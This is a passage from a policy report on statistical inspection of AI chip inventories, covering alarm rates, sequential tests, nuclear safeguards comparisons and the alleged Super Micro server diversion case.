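Now suppose that 1 percent of the sites, or five, have each diverted 1,000 chips. Inspectors make 20 visits to these sites, and 19 of the visits raise an alarm. The 1,980 visits to honest sites raise 40. Of the 59 alarms, 19 are real, or 32 percent, which is the earlier figure of about a third. Bayes' rule gives the same answer without counting visits:

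share of alarms that are real = h × (1 − β) / (h × (1 − β) + (1 − h) × α)

Here h is the share of visits that go to cheating sites, and α and β are the false alarm and miss probabilities, as before. With h = 0.01, α = 0.0204 and β = 0.043, the share of alarms that come from cheating sites is 0.00957 / (0.00957 + 0.0202), or 32 percent.

| Share of sites that cheat | 155 draws, c = 4 | The same, if honest rates vary | 155 draws, c = 5 |
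|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4% | 1% | 16% |
| 1% | 32% | 10% | 65% |
| 10% | 84% | 56% | 95% |

The last column, like the first, assumes that every honest site has a rate of 1 percent. Raising the tolerance by one chip cuts false alarms from 40 to 10 a year and doubles the share of alarms that are real when 1 percent of sites cheat. It also raises misses from 4 to 10 percent. But the share of sites that cheat, which nobody knows, matters as much as the test.

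The 32 percent figure also counts a cheating site again at each visit. If inspectors find the diversion after the first alarm, the five cheating sites produce only about five real alarms in the year, against 40 false ones, so about one alarm in nine is real.

A second alarm at the same site is strong evidence only if inspectors have first reset the site's baseline and seen its list corrected. Otherwise, when sites differ, the two results are not independent. In the beta example, an honest site that has raised one alarm raises another at the next visit more than 40 percent of the time, because its records are probably poor and nobody has corrected them.

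Officials should keep these numbers in mind when they speak about an alarm. "Inspectors found missing chips at the site" is accurate, but many readers will take it to mean that the operator sold them. With quarterly visits and a false alarm probability of 2 percent, about 8 percent of honest sites have an alarm in any one year. More than half have one within ten years, so if every alarm led to a public accusation, most long-standing honest operators would have been accused at least once.

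The nuclear manual offers a model for more careful wording. IAEA inspectors calculate a confidence interval for the missing material and compare it with zero and with the amount they want to be able to detect. The manual lists six possible results, each with its own description. In one example, 4.2 kilograms of plutonium are unaccounted for, with a 95 percent interval from −2.2 to 10.6 kilograms. Because the interval includes both zero and the 8 kilograms the inspectors want to be able to detect, the manual prescribes the conclusion that "little definitive can be said".

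Five discrepancies in 155 draws at the invented site lead to a similar conclusion. The 95 percent interval for the number of absent chips runs from about 210 to 1,470, and an honest site with average records would have around 200 absent. A fair statement would include the count, the number expected at an honest site and the fact that an inquiry has begun. It could add that most such alarms have had innocent causes, once the inspecting body has closed enough inquiries to show this.

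Staff at THORP, a plant in England that reprocessed used nuclear fuel, ignored frequent false alarms, according to the US Department of Energy bulletin *Significant Radioactive Leak at Sellafield due to Operational Complacency* (2005). A gauge meant to warn of liquid on the floor of a sealed cell gave more than 100 false alarms between July 2004 and March 2005, and operators investigated only two. During those months, a broken pipe was leaking dissolved fuel into the cell.

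### Stopping when the evidence is strong enough

The plans so far fix the number of draws in advance. The statistician Abraham Wald worked out in the 1940s how to decide after each observation whether to stop. For chips, the inspector keeps a score that starts at zero and measures how much better the results fit a site with diversion than an honest one. With an honest rate of 1 percent, and 5.95 percent absent after a diversion of 1,000 chips, each draw changes the score as follows:

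- if the chip is present, the score changes by ln(0.9405 / 0.99) = −0.051
- if it is absent, the score changes by ln(0.0595 / 0.01) = +1.78

The test raises an alarm when the score reaches ln((1 − β) / α) and clears the site when it falls to ln(β / (1 − α)). With both error probabilities, α and β, at 5 percent, the limits are +2.94 and −2.94. Each draw that finds the chip present lowers the score by 0.051, so a site with no absences clears after 58 draws. One absent chip adds 36 draws.

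| Absent chips so far | Alarm if found within | Site clears after |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no alarm | 58 draws |
| 1 | no alarm | 94 draws |
| 2 | 14 draws | 129 draws |
| 3 | 49 draws | 165 draws |
| 4 | 85 draws | 201 draws |

Slightly more than half of honest sites clear at the first opportunity. On average, the test needs about 83 draws at an honest site and about 56 at a site that has lost 1,000 chips. A fixed plan with similar error probabilities needs 128 draws. The actual false alarm probability is about 3 percent instead of 5, because an absent chip usually raises the score well past the upper limit.

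This saves computing time, but it complicates the visit. The operator must not learn early which chips come next, so the inspecting body has to put a few hundred serial numbers in random order beforehand and release them in small groups. It also has to set a maximum number of draws, because a few checks run past 200. An alarm after only 14 chips may be hard to defend to an operator, even though the calculation supports it, so the inspecting body could also require a minimum.

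For an operator with a different baseline, the inspecting body has to recalculate both steps of the score, since each includes the honest rate.

### Adding up several visits

A diversion of 200 chips raises the absence rate at the invented site from 1 to 2 percent, and the 155-chip plan detects it on only one visit in five. But the chips are still missing at the next visit, so evidence accumulates, and the simplest way to use it is to add up a year's results. Four visits give 620 draws, and a tolerance of 10 absences in total gives a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and a 69 percent chance of detecting the diversion. Testing each visit separately with a tolerance of four is worse on both counts, at 8 and 59 percent over the year. However, the yearly total is available only at the end of the year.

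Page's test, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, gives a running answer. After each visit, the inspecting body adds the number of discrepancies to a score and subtracts a fixed reference value k. If the score falls below zero, it returns to zero:

score after this visit = max(0, last score + discrepancies − k)

The score triggers an alarm when it reaches a limit. Bonner, Burr and colleagues (2017), in *Comprehensive Uncertainty Quantification in Nuclear Safeguards*, describe this procedure as a sequence of Wald's tests, in which the score restarts at zero when a single test would clear the site for good. The best k is about halfway between the honest average and the average that the test should detect. Here those averages are 1.55 and 3.1 discrepancies per visit, so k = 2 is close enough.

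Suppose that six visits find 2, 3, 2, 4, 3 and 4 discrepancies. None exceeds the tolerance of four, so the site would pass all six checks if each were judged separately. With k = 2, the cumulative score after each visit is 0, 1, 1, 3, 4 and 6, so a limit of 5 triggers an alarm at the sixth visit.

When a test's chance of raising an alarm depends on earlier visits, a single false alarm probability per visit no longer describes it well. Avenhaus, Beedgen and Sellinschegg point out in *Test Procedures to Detect a Loss of Material* (1985) that nearly every test eventually raises a false alarm if it continues forever. The useful measure is the average number of visits until the first false alarm, which is 1/α for independent checks with a false alarm probability of α per visit.

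| Rule (155 draws per visit) | Visits until a false alarm | Visits to detect 200 diverted chips | Visits to detect 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each visit alone, c = 4 | 49 | 5.1 | 1.0 |
| Each visit alone, c = 5 | 203 | 11 | 1.1 |
| Page's test, k = 2, limit 5 | 80 | 5.0 | 1.2 |
| Page's test, k = 2, limit 7 | about 240 | 6.9 | 1.4 |

With the higher limit, Page's test gives fewer false alarms than separate checks with a tolerance of five. It detects the small diversion after seven visits instead of eleven, a year sooner with quarterly visits, but detects the large diversion slightly later.

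### How these tests have performed in nuclear accounting

Nuclear accountants face a harder version of this problem because they weigh and sample material instead of counting objects. Shoman (2024) notes in *MAPIT User's Guide* that no measurement except counting is completely accurate. MAPIT, a program that evaluates nuclear accounting, includes Page's test.

Bonner and colleagues simulated a year of monthly material balances at a plant and set every test to give a false alarm in 5 percent of years. When the plant lost material equal to 0.3 standard deviations of the measurement error every month, testing each balance separately detected the loss 7 percent of the time, barely above the false alarm rate. Page's test detected it 71 percent of the time. The best possible test, which requires knowing the pattern of the loss in advance, detected it 82 percent of the time.

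Page's test did this well only after an adjustment. An error in measuring the stock at the end of January affects the January and February balances in opposite directions, so neighboring balances are correlated. The statisticians corrected for this by subtracting from each balance the part predictable from earlier balances. Without this correction, Page's test found the loss only 18 percent of the time.

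Persistent errors, such as those from a badly calibrated scale, removed most of the advantage. In two further examples with large persistent errors, Bonner and colleagues found that Page's test detected the steady loss only 9 and 7 percent of the time. Even the best possible test detected it only 15 and 11 percent of the time, so a better statistical method could not have solved the problem.

Avenhaus, Beedgen and Sellinschegg found a related weakness in 1985. They simulated 60 five-day balances at a large reprocessing plant, again with 5 percent false alarms in total. When 30 kilograms of plutonium disappeared over 40 of the periods, Page's test on adjusted balances detected the loss 55 to 89 percent of the time, depending on when it began. Testing each balance alone detected it 10 to 13 percent of the time. But when the loss ran from the first period to the last, Page's test detected even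 a 500-kilogram loss only 26 percent of the time, while simple running sums of the unadjusted balances detected it 90 to 94 percent of the time. The adjustment estimates what is normal from the plant's own history, which includes any loss that began in the first period.

The same could happen with chips if an inspecting body set an operator's baseline from its first few visits. An operator that had diverted 200 chips before the first visit would get a baseline of about 2 percent, and Page's test would never detect the diversion. Baselines taken from the maker's repair records or from other sites with the same chips avoid this problem.

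Setting the baseline too low causes false alarms. If an honest site has a true rate of 2 percent and the inspecting body assumes 1 percent, the site's discrepancies look exactly like a diversion of 200 chips, and Page's test with a limit of 7 raises a false alarm after about seven visits on average. More visits make a false alarm more likely. An error in the baseline therefore does the same harm as a badly calibrated scale, even though counting chips has no measurement error of its own.

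Both studies recommend pairing tests. Bonner and colleagues combined one Page's test tuned for sudden losses with another tuned for slow losses. The chance of detecting a large loss in the last month of the year rose from 56 to 80 percent, and detection of the slow loss did not get worse. Avenhaus and colleagues would combine a running sum of unadjusted balances with a test on adjusted ones, but they warn that using every available test at once would cause too many false alarms. For chips, an inspecting body could keep the 155-chip plan with c = 5 for sudden diversion and run Page's test with a limit of 7 alongside it. Together they would raise a false alarm at most about once in 110 visits on average.

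An inspecting body also has to decide how long to run the score. Avenhaus and colleagues note that a safeguards authority has to declare at regular intervals that nobody has diverted material, which fits badly with a test that never ends. If the inspecting body reset the score to zero with each annual declaration, it would discard the evidence built up against a diverter. It could instead publish a yearly result for each site and carry the score over.

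Even a clear trend is useful only if staff take it seriously. At THORP, the difference between the material that entered the plant and the material it could account for was 0.59 percent in the summer of 2004, when the normal margin was ±0.45 percent, according to the trade magazine Modern Power Systems. DOE reports that the accounting staff were not concerned. In March 2005 the difference was 3 percent, and although an independent check confirmed the figure, staff attributed it to an error in a complex calculation. In April it reached 3.9 percent and, a day later, 9 percent. By the time a camera inspection found the leak, about 19 tons of dissolved uranium, plutonium and fission products lay on the floor of the cell.

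## How diversion can pass as ordinary absence, and what records prevent it

A tolerance meant for innocent absences also covers diverted chips, as long as total absences stay within it. If inspectors allow for 1 percent of chips to be absent at a site of 20,000, and only 0.3 percent are absent for innocent reasons, the operator can divert 140 and look no different from an honest site with average records. Operators lose most of this room if they have to report absences before the inspecting body draws its sample, and if somebody else can confirm the reasons. Neither measure helps if an inspector accepts a sticker as proof that a chip is there, a weakness that US prosecutors say a group of smugglers tried to exploit in 2025.

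### The slack inside a tolerance

The 155-chip plan, which raises an alarm at the fifth discrepancy, allows for 200 innocent absences among the 20,000 chips at the invented site. With quick repairs and good records, only 60 chips might be innocently absent. If the operator then diverts 140 more, the check raises an alarm on 2 percent of visits, the same rate as at an honest site with 200 chips away.

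| True honest absence rate | Chips absent for innocent reasons | Room for diversion | At fifty such sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03% | 6 | 194 | 9,700 |
| 0.3% | 60 | 140 | 7,000 |
| 0.74% | 148 | 52 | 2,600 |
| 1% | 200 | 0 | 0 |

The best-run sites leave the most room to hide diversion. The lowest rate in the table is the estimate for the Delta supercomputer. A diverter can also exceed a total of 200 if he accepts some risk of an alarm. At a site with 60 innocent absences, he could take about 255 chips and raise an alarm on only one visit in ten.

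If fifty sites each lost 140 chips, one visit to each would produce one alarm in total on average, as many as the inspecting body would expect from fifty honest sites. The 7,000 missing chips would be enough for a large project. Baker notes that training PaLM, a 2022 Google language model, took about 6,000 chips for two months. The largest training runs now use far more chips, though the chips are also faster.

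Giving each operator its own baseline leaves less room to hide diversion. Under the plan for operators with a baseline of 0.2 percent (90 draws and a tolerance of one), 23 percent of visits to the site that had diverted 140 chips would trigger an alarm, instead of 2 percent. But an operator can inflate its own baseline by exaggerating its repairs, so the repair figures also need independent confirmation.

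### A cap in absolute numbers

If the tolerance is a percentage, the number of chips that may be unaccounted for grows with the total stock. One percent of a million chips is 10,000, the lower end of what Baker counts as a serious violation. One percent of two million is 20,000, although the number of chips needed for a dangerous training run does not grow with the stock. Governments could instead cap the number of chips that may be unaccounted for at any time. If they set the cap at 1,000 for a stock of a million, the proportional share of a site with 20,000 chips would be 20.

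Random sampling cannot enforce a cap that small, since finding one of 20 missing chips takes about 2,780 draws. The cap has to apply to a list the inspecting body can count in full, such as a list of every chip the operator reports as absent and that nobody else has yet confirmed.

The cap must allow for both the removal rate and the time the maker takes to confirm returns. At the pessimistic removal rate of 9 percent a year, the invented site removes 4.9 chips a day. If the maker takes ten days to confirm each return, about 49 chips will be awaiting confirmation. The site could not meet a cap of 20, but a cap of 70 would leave room for busy weeks. At the 0.82 percent measured for Delta's H100s, only four or five chips would be waiting.

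A cap on all absences would be unfair to large sites. A site with 200,000 chips and a legitimate absence rate of 0.3 percent has 600 chips away. Counting only unconfirmed absences reduces the problem, but a site ten times as large still has ten times as many confirmations pending. The inspecting body could therefore divide the total allowance among operators in proportion to their chips, and lower every share when the total stock of chips grows. An operator with fifty sites would get one allowance for the whole company instead of fifty to exploit.

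### Whether to publish the tolerance

The main argument for keeping the tolerance secret is that an operator who knows it can calculate how many chips he can safely take. If he has to guess, he may take fewer. But the number is hard to keep secret. An operator who passes with four discrepancies and faces an inquiry after five has found the limit, and inspectors who know it may reveal it after they change jobs.

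There are good reasons to publish the alarm threshold. Inspector leadership, which deters violations in Avenhaus's treaty model, requires an announced threshold. Honest operators need to know how accurate their records must be. A state that cannot see the threshold may also suspect that inspectors apply it more strictly to their rivals than to their friends.

The inspecting body could publish the method but vary the tolerance, for instance by choosing two, three or four at random for each visit. The site that had diverted 140 chips would then trigger an alarm on about 10 percent of visits instead of 2 percent. However, an honest site with 1 percent of its chips away would also have a 10 percent chance of an alarm, and two honest operators with three discrepancies each might get different results by luck, which would be hard to defend.

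It seems better to publish a rule that a diverter gains almost nothing by knowing, such as a tolerance of zero or one unreported absences. The inspecting body would still have to keep the visit date and the sampled serial numbers secret.

### Evidence for each explanation

A return form that the operator filled in shows only what the operator claims. Better evidence comes from somebody who has no reason to help the operator, reaches the inspecting body without passing through the operator, and identifies the chip by its serial number.

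| Explanation | Evidence that would confirm it | How a diverter could fake it |
|---|---|---|
| Failed, still on site | The failed unit, kept for viewing | A replica with a copied label |
| Returned to the maker | The maker's own record of the serial number it received | Help from an insider at the maker |
| Moving to another site | A receipt from that site, and the chip itself | Control of both sites |
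| Entered under the wrong number | A signed identity report from the chip in the slot | A connection that passes the request to a chip elsewhere |
| Scrapped | A destruction certificate from a witness | A certificate for chips that he sold |

A failed unit is easiest to check while it is still in the building. If operators had to keep each one for 14 days before shipping it, the invented site would have about 69 modules in its cage at the 9 percent removal rate, and about six at the rate of Delta's H100s. An inspector could look at all of them in an afternoon. Since a dead chip cannot produce a cryptographic signature, she might also send a few, chosen at random, to the maker to confirm that they are real.

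An inspector can check a returned unit only by visiting the maker, but the inspecting body can compare the operator's and maker's records in full. If the operator reports 148 chips away for repair and the maker has 60 open returns from that customer, the other 88 need another explanation. The maker has to read the number from the chip itself when it arrives. If its staff only copy the number from the shipping form, a diverter can send back an old module under the number of a chip he has sold. When the maker exchanges a module, its record should link the old number to the new one so that the operator can delete the old entry the same day.

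A chip in transit should have a deadline. The hypothetical agreement that Baker describes would allow AI chips only in production facilities, data centers, storage, places that destroy old chips, and "time-limited" transit between them. It would also put cameras and GPS devices on the vehicles. At a site with 20,000 chips that moves 5 percent of them each year, about 38 are on the road at any moment if every trip takes 14 days, and 11 if every trip takes four. A shorter limit therefore lets a diverter pass off fewer missing chips as in transit. The receiving site often belongs to the same operator, so its receipt proves little until an inspector has spot-checked some of the chips that arrived there. A chip on loan needs the same evidence from the borrower.

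If a chip seems to be missing because its identity was entered wrongly, it should still be in its slot. Inspectors can confirm which chip it is by checking its signed identity report against the maker's list of keys. The maker's sales record should also show that this chip went to the operator. The inspecting body should record which chip explains the wrong entry. Otherwise the operator could use the same unlisted chip to excuse another missing one at the next visit.

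Inspectors can't examine a chip that has been destroyed, so the evidence has to exist beforehand. To guard against an operator falsely reporting that it melted chips, Baker suggests that inspectors watch the destruction and leave cameras running. He also mentions a simpler alternative, which is to make operators store retired chips until they are unusable or obsolete before destroying them. If the invented site retired 1 percent of its chips a year and had to store them for five years, it would hold 1,000 old modules, which inspectors could sample like any others.

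### Declaring first and drawing second

The timing of an explanation matters as much as the evidence for it. Suppose an operator has diverted 140 chips and the inspector samples 155. The sample will include only about one of the diverted chips, so if the operator may explain absences after the draw, he needs false papers for one chip. If he must report absences before the draw, he needs false papers for all 140 and must choose a reason for each without knowing which ones the inspector will examine.

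Under such a rule, the operator files a list of absent chips at a fixed time every day. Each entry gives the serial number, the reason, the date, the chip's current location and the name of someone who can confirm it. The operator can add a dated correction to a filed entry but cannot change it. The inspecting body then announces its visit and draws its sample from the whole inventory, including the chips on the absence list.

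A sampled chip that is not on the absence list must be in its slot, with zero or one exceptions allowed. If the chip is on the list, the inspector checks whether it is at its declared location, which is the cage, the maker's workshop or the other site. Its absence from the slot is then not a discrepancy, but a false entry is a serious one because the operator made a specific claim that was wrong.

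The inspector should also check extra entries from the absence list, because a diverter would have to list the diverted chips there. If 140 of the 200 entries are false, checking five at random has a 99.8 percent chance of finding at least one of them.

| Rule at a site with 60 innocent absences and 140 diverted chips | Checks | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Count every absence, tolerance of four | 155 chips | 2% |
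| Absences reported first; diverter leaves his chips off the list | 155 chips, tolerance of zero | 66% |
| The same, with a larger sample | 427 chips, tolerance of zero | 95% |
| Absences reported first; diverter lists his chips with false reasons | 5 entries from the list | 99.8% |

The last row assumes that a check always exposes a false entry. If the diverter's papers survived half of the checks, five checks would catch him 88 percent of the time and ten would catch him almost 99 percent. The quality of the evidence matters, but the evidence doesn't have to be perfect, because the diverter has to fool the inspector repeatedly.

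A near-zero tolerance is fair only if honest operators rarely have unreported absences. If an operator files once a day, a removed chip goes unreported for half a day on average. At the 9 percent removal rate, two or three chips at the invented site are removed but unreported at a random moment, and 155 draws would find one on about 2 percent of visits. With weekly filing, this would happen on about one visit in eight. The operator can usually explain such an absence immediately, since the chip should still be in the cage with a repair ticket from that day.

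Mistyped numbers are a bigger threat, and an operator would have to correct them before the rule took effect. If one entry in 1,000 were wrong, a sample of 155 would include at least one error on 14 percent of visits. A signed reply from the chip in the slot would resolve most of these errors, though H100s may not be able to give one that an inspector can trust.

A careful diverter would hide a few false entries among many true ones. If he lists only ten diverted chips with 60 that are absent for ordinary reasons, the inspector has to check 17 of the 70 entries to have a 95 percent chance of finding a false one. The diverter gains little by repeating this at many sites. With two checks at each of fifty such sites, the chance that all fifty pass is less than one in a million. Spreading the loss helped him under a tolerance of four, but here no false entries are tolerated at any site.

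An operator could also list every chip it might want to divert from the start, with a vague reason. The cap on unconfirmed absences limits this, and so would an expiry date on each entry. A chip reported as "at the maker" for 200 days without confirmation should count as unexplained.

### Notice periods and holding periods

Inspectors have to give some notice to get access to a site. The inspecting body can rely only on the last absence list filed before the announcement, so that operators gain nothing by changing their records during the notice period. Operators may still use the time to bring chips back, so Baker's advice to keep the notice short and the timing random applies.

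An operator with several buildings could also show the same chips twice by moving them ahead of the inspector and changing their labels. Simultaneous visits would prevent this, and so would seals that inspectors put on the chips they have checked. Baker reports that the IAEA verified 25,000 seals in 2019 and 2020, so inspectors know how to use seals on a large scale. He also suggests that inspectors watch the exits and check whatever leaves the rooms they have not yet reached.

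Operators would have to give notice of what they plan to ship. The 14 days' notice in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues lets the inspecting body look at a large transfer before it leaves. The period is too short to have much effect on smaller transfers, because with four visits a year at random times, the chance that one falls within a given 14 days is 14 percent.

A site may claim that it has just shipped the chips inspectors ask to see. To address this, Baker proposes a minimum holding time. He compares it to the IAEA's "mailbox declarations", in which a plant operator commits to a record of its material before knowing whether inspectors will come. If a site has to keep each chip for 30 days after receiving it, random visits four times a year have a 28 percent chance of finding the chip there. With a 90-day minimum, the chance is 63 percent. Baker doesn't suggest how long the minimum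 should be.

A long holding period burdens distributors more than data centers, which keep their chips for years anyway. A distributor that normally passes on its stock within a week would have to hold about four times as much under a 30-day rule, and its customers would wait three weeks longer. Chips that arrive broken need an exemption, because making an operator keep a dead module for 90 days would serve no purpose. A diverter could use that exemption as another excuse for missing chips, so the inspecting body should grant it only when the maker confirms that it has received the chip.

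### The Super Micro case

All of these rules assume that an inspector can tell a real chip from an imitation. The criminal case against three men linked to Super Micro concerns the opposite of a false alarm, where an inspection finds the right serial numbers even though the equipment is gone.

Charges became public in March 2026 against Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a broker. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges in *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* that the men arranged for a company in Southeast Asia to order about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 as if for its own use. Prosecutors allege that the company had the servers repacked in unmarked boxes and sent on to China, including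 at least $510 million worth between late April and mid-May 2025.

Prosecutors say the men then set up thousands of non-working replicas where the buyer was supposed to be storing the real servers, to deceive Super Micro's compliance team. Photographs in the press release show some of the replicas in a rented warehouse, staged for an audit by Super Micro in August 2025. Some of the same replicas allegedly reappeared for a Commerce Department inspection, which took place in December 2025 according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, a summary of the indictment. Before that inspection, Sun and another broker allegedly used a hair dryer to remove labels and serial-number stickers, then put them on the replicas and their boxes, while surveillance cameras recorded them.

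Prosecutors say the replicas were part of "an attempt to pass" the Commerce inspection, but not what the auditors or the Commerce officer concluded, so either visit may have raised an alarm. The number of diverted servers is also unclear. In *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, the Justice Department headquarters version of the announcement, an FBI official speaks of hundreds, which is hard to reconcile with thousands of replicas.

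Sun, one of the three people charged, pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026 to four counts. *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (The Indian Express) lists the counts as conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice. His sentencing is due in September 2027, according to *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty. Chang had not appeared in court by late November, according to *The Other Nvidia Romance With an Executive at a Company* (Hindustan Times). The charges against both remain allegations. Super Micro is not a defendant, and it said in August that a review led by independent board members had found no evidence that its current senior managers knew of the scheme.

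If the allegations are accurate, an inspector who read only the labels would have found that they all matched, whatever her sample size or tolerance. Testing whether the servers worked would have exposed the replicas quickly. If half of the boxes in a warehouse contain replicas, an inspector who opens four at random and switches on the contents has a 94 percent chance of finding at least one. If 5 percent do, she has to open 59 for a 95 percent chance. She needs a power supply and a few hours, and she has to choose the boxes herself because the operator would steer her to the real ones.

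Switching a server on shows that it works, but confirming that it is the declared one requires the signed identity report. Of the three NVIDIA models named in the indictment (the B200, H100 and H200), only the B200 belongs to the newer generations whose identity NVIDIA's fleet service can verify.

The case also affects how much inspectors can conclude from a failed unit in a cage. Nobody expects a broken module to work, so a non-working replica with the right sticker can pass for one. An operator with 140 chips to hide could report them as failed and fill a cage with imitations. Sending a random few of the failed units to the maker would expose this, if the maker is honest.

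### The cost of the records, and makers who are slow, partial or complicit

The daily lists take little work for a large operator. At the 9 percent rate, the invented site has 1,800 removals a year. If each removal needs one entry when the chip leaves its slot, one when the maker receives it and one when a chip comes back, that is about 15 entries a day. At the rate of Delta's H100s, there would be one or two a day. Technicians already write repair tickets, and software could turn most of them into entries. The storage rules cost more, since old and failed modules need a locked room and somebody to look after it.

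Operators may object more strongly to what the lists reveal. An absence list updated daily shows how often each chip model fails, information that Google, for one, keeps confidential. It also shows when a company is moving hardware. The inspecting body would have to protect the lists as carefully as the locations of the data centers, and inspectors at one company's site should not see another company's lists.

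The maker's records are the strongest evidence for the most common explanation of an absence, a return to the maker. The scheme therefore depends on makers confirming returns quickly, which they may have little reason to do. If a maker takes 60 days to confirm a return, an honest operator at the 9 percent rate has about 300 unconfirmed absences, far above any useful cap. The operator should not be penalized for that. Governments could require makers to confirm receipt within a few days as a condition of selling the chips. Late confirmations would then count against the maker.

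A maker may also answer only some requests. According to Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion*, Singapore has been investigating the alleged diversion of AI servers, and its Home Affairs Ministry complained in November 2026 that Super Micro had given it only limited cooperation. The company says it was responsive to Singapore and cooperated fully with American and Taiwanese officials. An inspecting body without legal power over a foreign maker could face a similar dispute over return records.

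The allegations against Liaw and Chang show how insiders could corrupt the evidence. According to the summary of the indictment, a compliance team at Super Micro put shipments on hold and ordered audits as the buyer's purchases grew. Liaw and Chang allegedly tried to get the holds removed. Chang also allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor, managed access during audits and helped produce false leases, which made it appear that the buyer had enough data-center space for its servers. People in such positions could probably have produced a false return record too.

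An inspecting body can make a false return harder to fake by requesting records from companies that do not share staff. An AI server usually has at least two makers, one for the chips and one for the machine around them, and a courier carries the returned part. A false return would need matching records from all of them. The maker's repair workshop can also be a declared site with its own inventory. Inspectors could then pick a supposedly returned chip at random from that inventory and ask to see it. If fifty sites each had 148 chips away for repair, the workshops would hold up to 7,400 chips, enough for a useful sample.

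Return records can also expose sites with too few returns. At Delta's lowest replacement rate, 0.36 percent, a data center running 20,000 chips would need about 72 replacements a year, so a site with no returns would be very unusual. Replicas do not fail, and a smuggler's customer cannot openly send back diverted chips that do. NVIDIA provides no service or support for diverted systems, a spokesperson told Gerut (2026) in *Supermicro's cofounder was just arrested for allegedly smuggling $2.5 billion in GPUs*. This test works only for chips that are supposed to be running. The servers in the Super Micro case were supposedly in storage, where no failures would be expected. An inspector could still have asked why a company would buy $2.5 billion worth of servers and leave so many of them in boxes.

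## What inspectors should do after a discrepancy

One missing chip justifies questions about that chip. The inspector can reread the label, look for an unlisted chip that explains the error, ask for records and check them with the maker. An alarm justifies more, including a larger sample and a second inspection at short notice. The inquiry needs a fixed end date and a status for cases that nobody can settle, because otherwise a diverter can keep it open for years. US export officers have such a status, "unverified". They gave it to 94 of 676 checks tied to Russia and Belarus in fiscal years 2022 and 2023, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026). In 34 of those 94, officials had skipped a required follow-up or completed it only after the auditors asked.

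### From a missing chip to a finding

The proposals for chip inspections contain little about what should follow a missing chip, beyond clarification and further investigation. The sequence below sets out the steps for the invented data center. The suggested time limits run from the day of the visit. The last is 60 days, the same time the IAEA usually allows itself to issue a formal statement on an inspection, according to its safeguards glossary (IAEA 2022).

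| Step | Purpose | Time limit | How the step can end the matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reread the label and query the chip | Remove reading errors | Minutes | The number matches |
| Look for a matching surplus | Detect a clerical error or an unrecorded swap | Same visit | An unlisted chip explains the entry |
| Ask for documents | Get a specific claim about where the chip is | Day 2 | It can't, but it shows inspectors where to look |
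| Confirm with the maker or receiving site | Check the claim with somebody else | Day 10 | They report the number they read from the chip |
| View the unit elsewhere | See the chip itself | Day 14 | An inspector matches it there |
| Enlarge the sample or count the site | Learn whether the case is isolated | Before leaving the site | Unresolved discrepancies stay within their tolerance |
| Request clarification formally | Put questions and answers on record | Sent by day 15, answered by day 45 | The reply contains evidence that inspectors can check |
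| Inspect at short notice | Test the reply | By day 55, with 24 hours' notice or less | The chips are where the reply places them |
| Refer for a finding | Decide the case | Day 60 | Explained, unverified or diverted |

The inspector should reread the label before counting a discrepancy, because she may have misread a digit. Only discrepancies that remain after a second reading should count toward the tolerance. If the slot holds a different chip, she should apply the surplus test before moving on.

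The operator's reply to the document request should contain the same details as an entry on the daily absence list. The operator should also have to preserve its shipping logs and camera recordings from that day on, since many camera systems overwrite old footage.

To hide which chips are in doubt, the inspecting body can ask the maker about 50 of the operator's serial numbers at once.

After an alarm, the inspector should draw more serial numbers before she leaves. She has to find out whether the missing chips are isolated cases before anyone can bring in chips from another building. On Baker's assumption about lost computing time, checking another 295 chips would reduce the hypothetical site's yearly capacity by 0.4 percent. Opening all 2,500 servers would reduce it by at least 3.4 percent. A full count should therefore start with digital replies from the chips, and inspectors should check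 by hand only those that don't respond.

The formal request lists each unresolved serial number, what the inspectors found, what the operator has said so far and what evidence would resolve the discrepancy. A named manager signs the reply. If the manager says the chips are in a store room across town, inspectors can go there the next morning. They can also visit the operator's other sites that day, as the IAEA does to catch plants that lend each other material.

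People who did not carry out the inspection should make the finding. If they have neither evidence of diversion nor an innocent explanation, the finding should be "unverified".

### What one missing chip justifies

The first five steps, up to viewing the unit elsewhere, concern a single chip and disturb almost nobody, so one discrepancy justifies them. They have to be light because inspectors will need them often. With 155 draws and 1 percent of chips absent for innocent reasons, 79 percent of visits to honest sites produce at least one discrepancy. A regime with 2,000 visits a year would have to follow up about 3,100 discrepancies. If each visit with a discrepancy led to a second inspection, the regime would need nearly 1,600 extra visits a year for honest sites alone.

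The other four steps involve the rest of the site and should normally wait for an alarm. The exceptions are discoveries that an honest absence rate does not explain, such as a replica with a copied label, a broken inspection seal, a false entry on the absence list or a refusal to open a room. Any one of these is enough for a formal request and a short-notice inspection, even if all 155 sampled numbers match. Inspectors should still inquire before reaching a conclusion, because there may be an ordinary explanation. An operator may need an hour to shut a server down safely, or a careless technician may have damaged a seal.

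### Five missing chips, one of them unresolved

Suppose an inspector at the hypothetical site samples 155 serial numbers and six do not match. The inspector rereads a scratched label, which resolves one mismatch. The remaining five exceed the tolerance of four, so the visit raises an alarm.

| What the inspector finds in the slot | What settles the discrepancy | Day |
|---|---|---|
| A working chip whose number has two digits in a different order | The maker sold that chip to the operator and never made one with the declared number | 3 |
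| A spare | The failed module is in the cage, with a repair ticket | 0 |
| A spare, with a return form for the old module | The maker confirms the number it read on arrival | 8 |
| Nothing, because a technician moved the module to another site | An inspector sees it there | 12 |
| Nothing; staff think somebody scrapped the module last year | No certificate, ticket or witness turns up | Unresolved |

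Because of the alarm, the inspector samples another 295 chips before she leaves, for a total of 450. Three more do not match, about as many as she would expect at an honest site, and all three turn out to be with the manufacturer. That leaves one unresolved chip in 450, which is within the tolerance of the earlier plan for unresolved discrepancies. That plan assumes that honest operators can explain 95 percent of their missing chips. The inquiry can close without a formal request.

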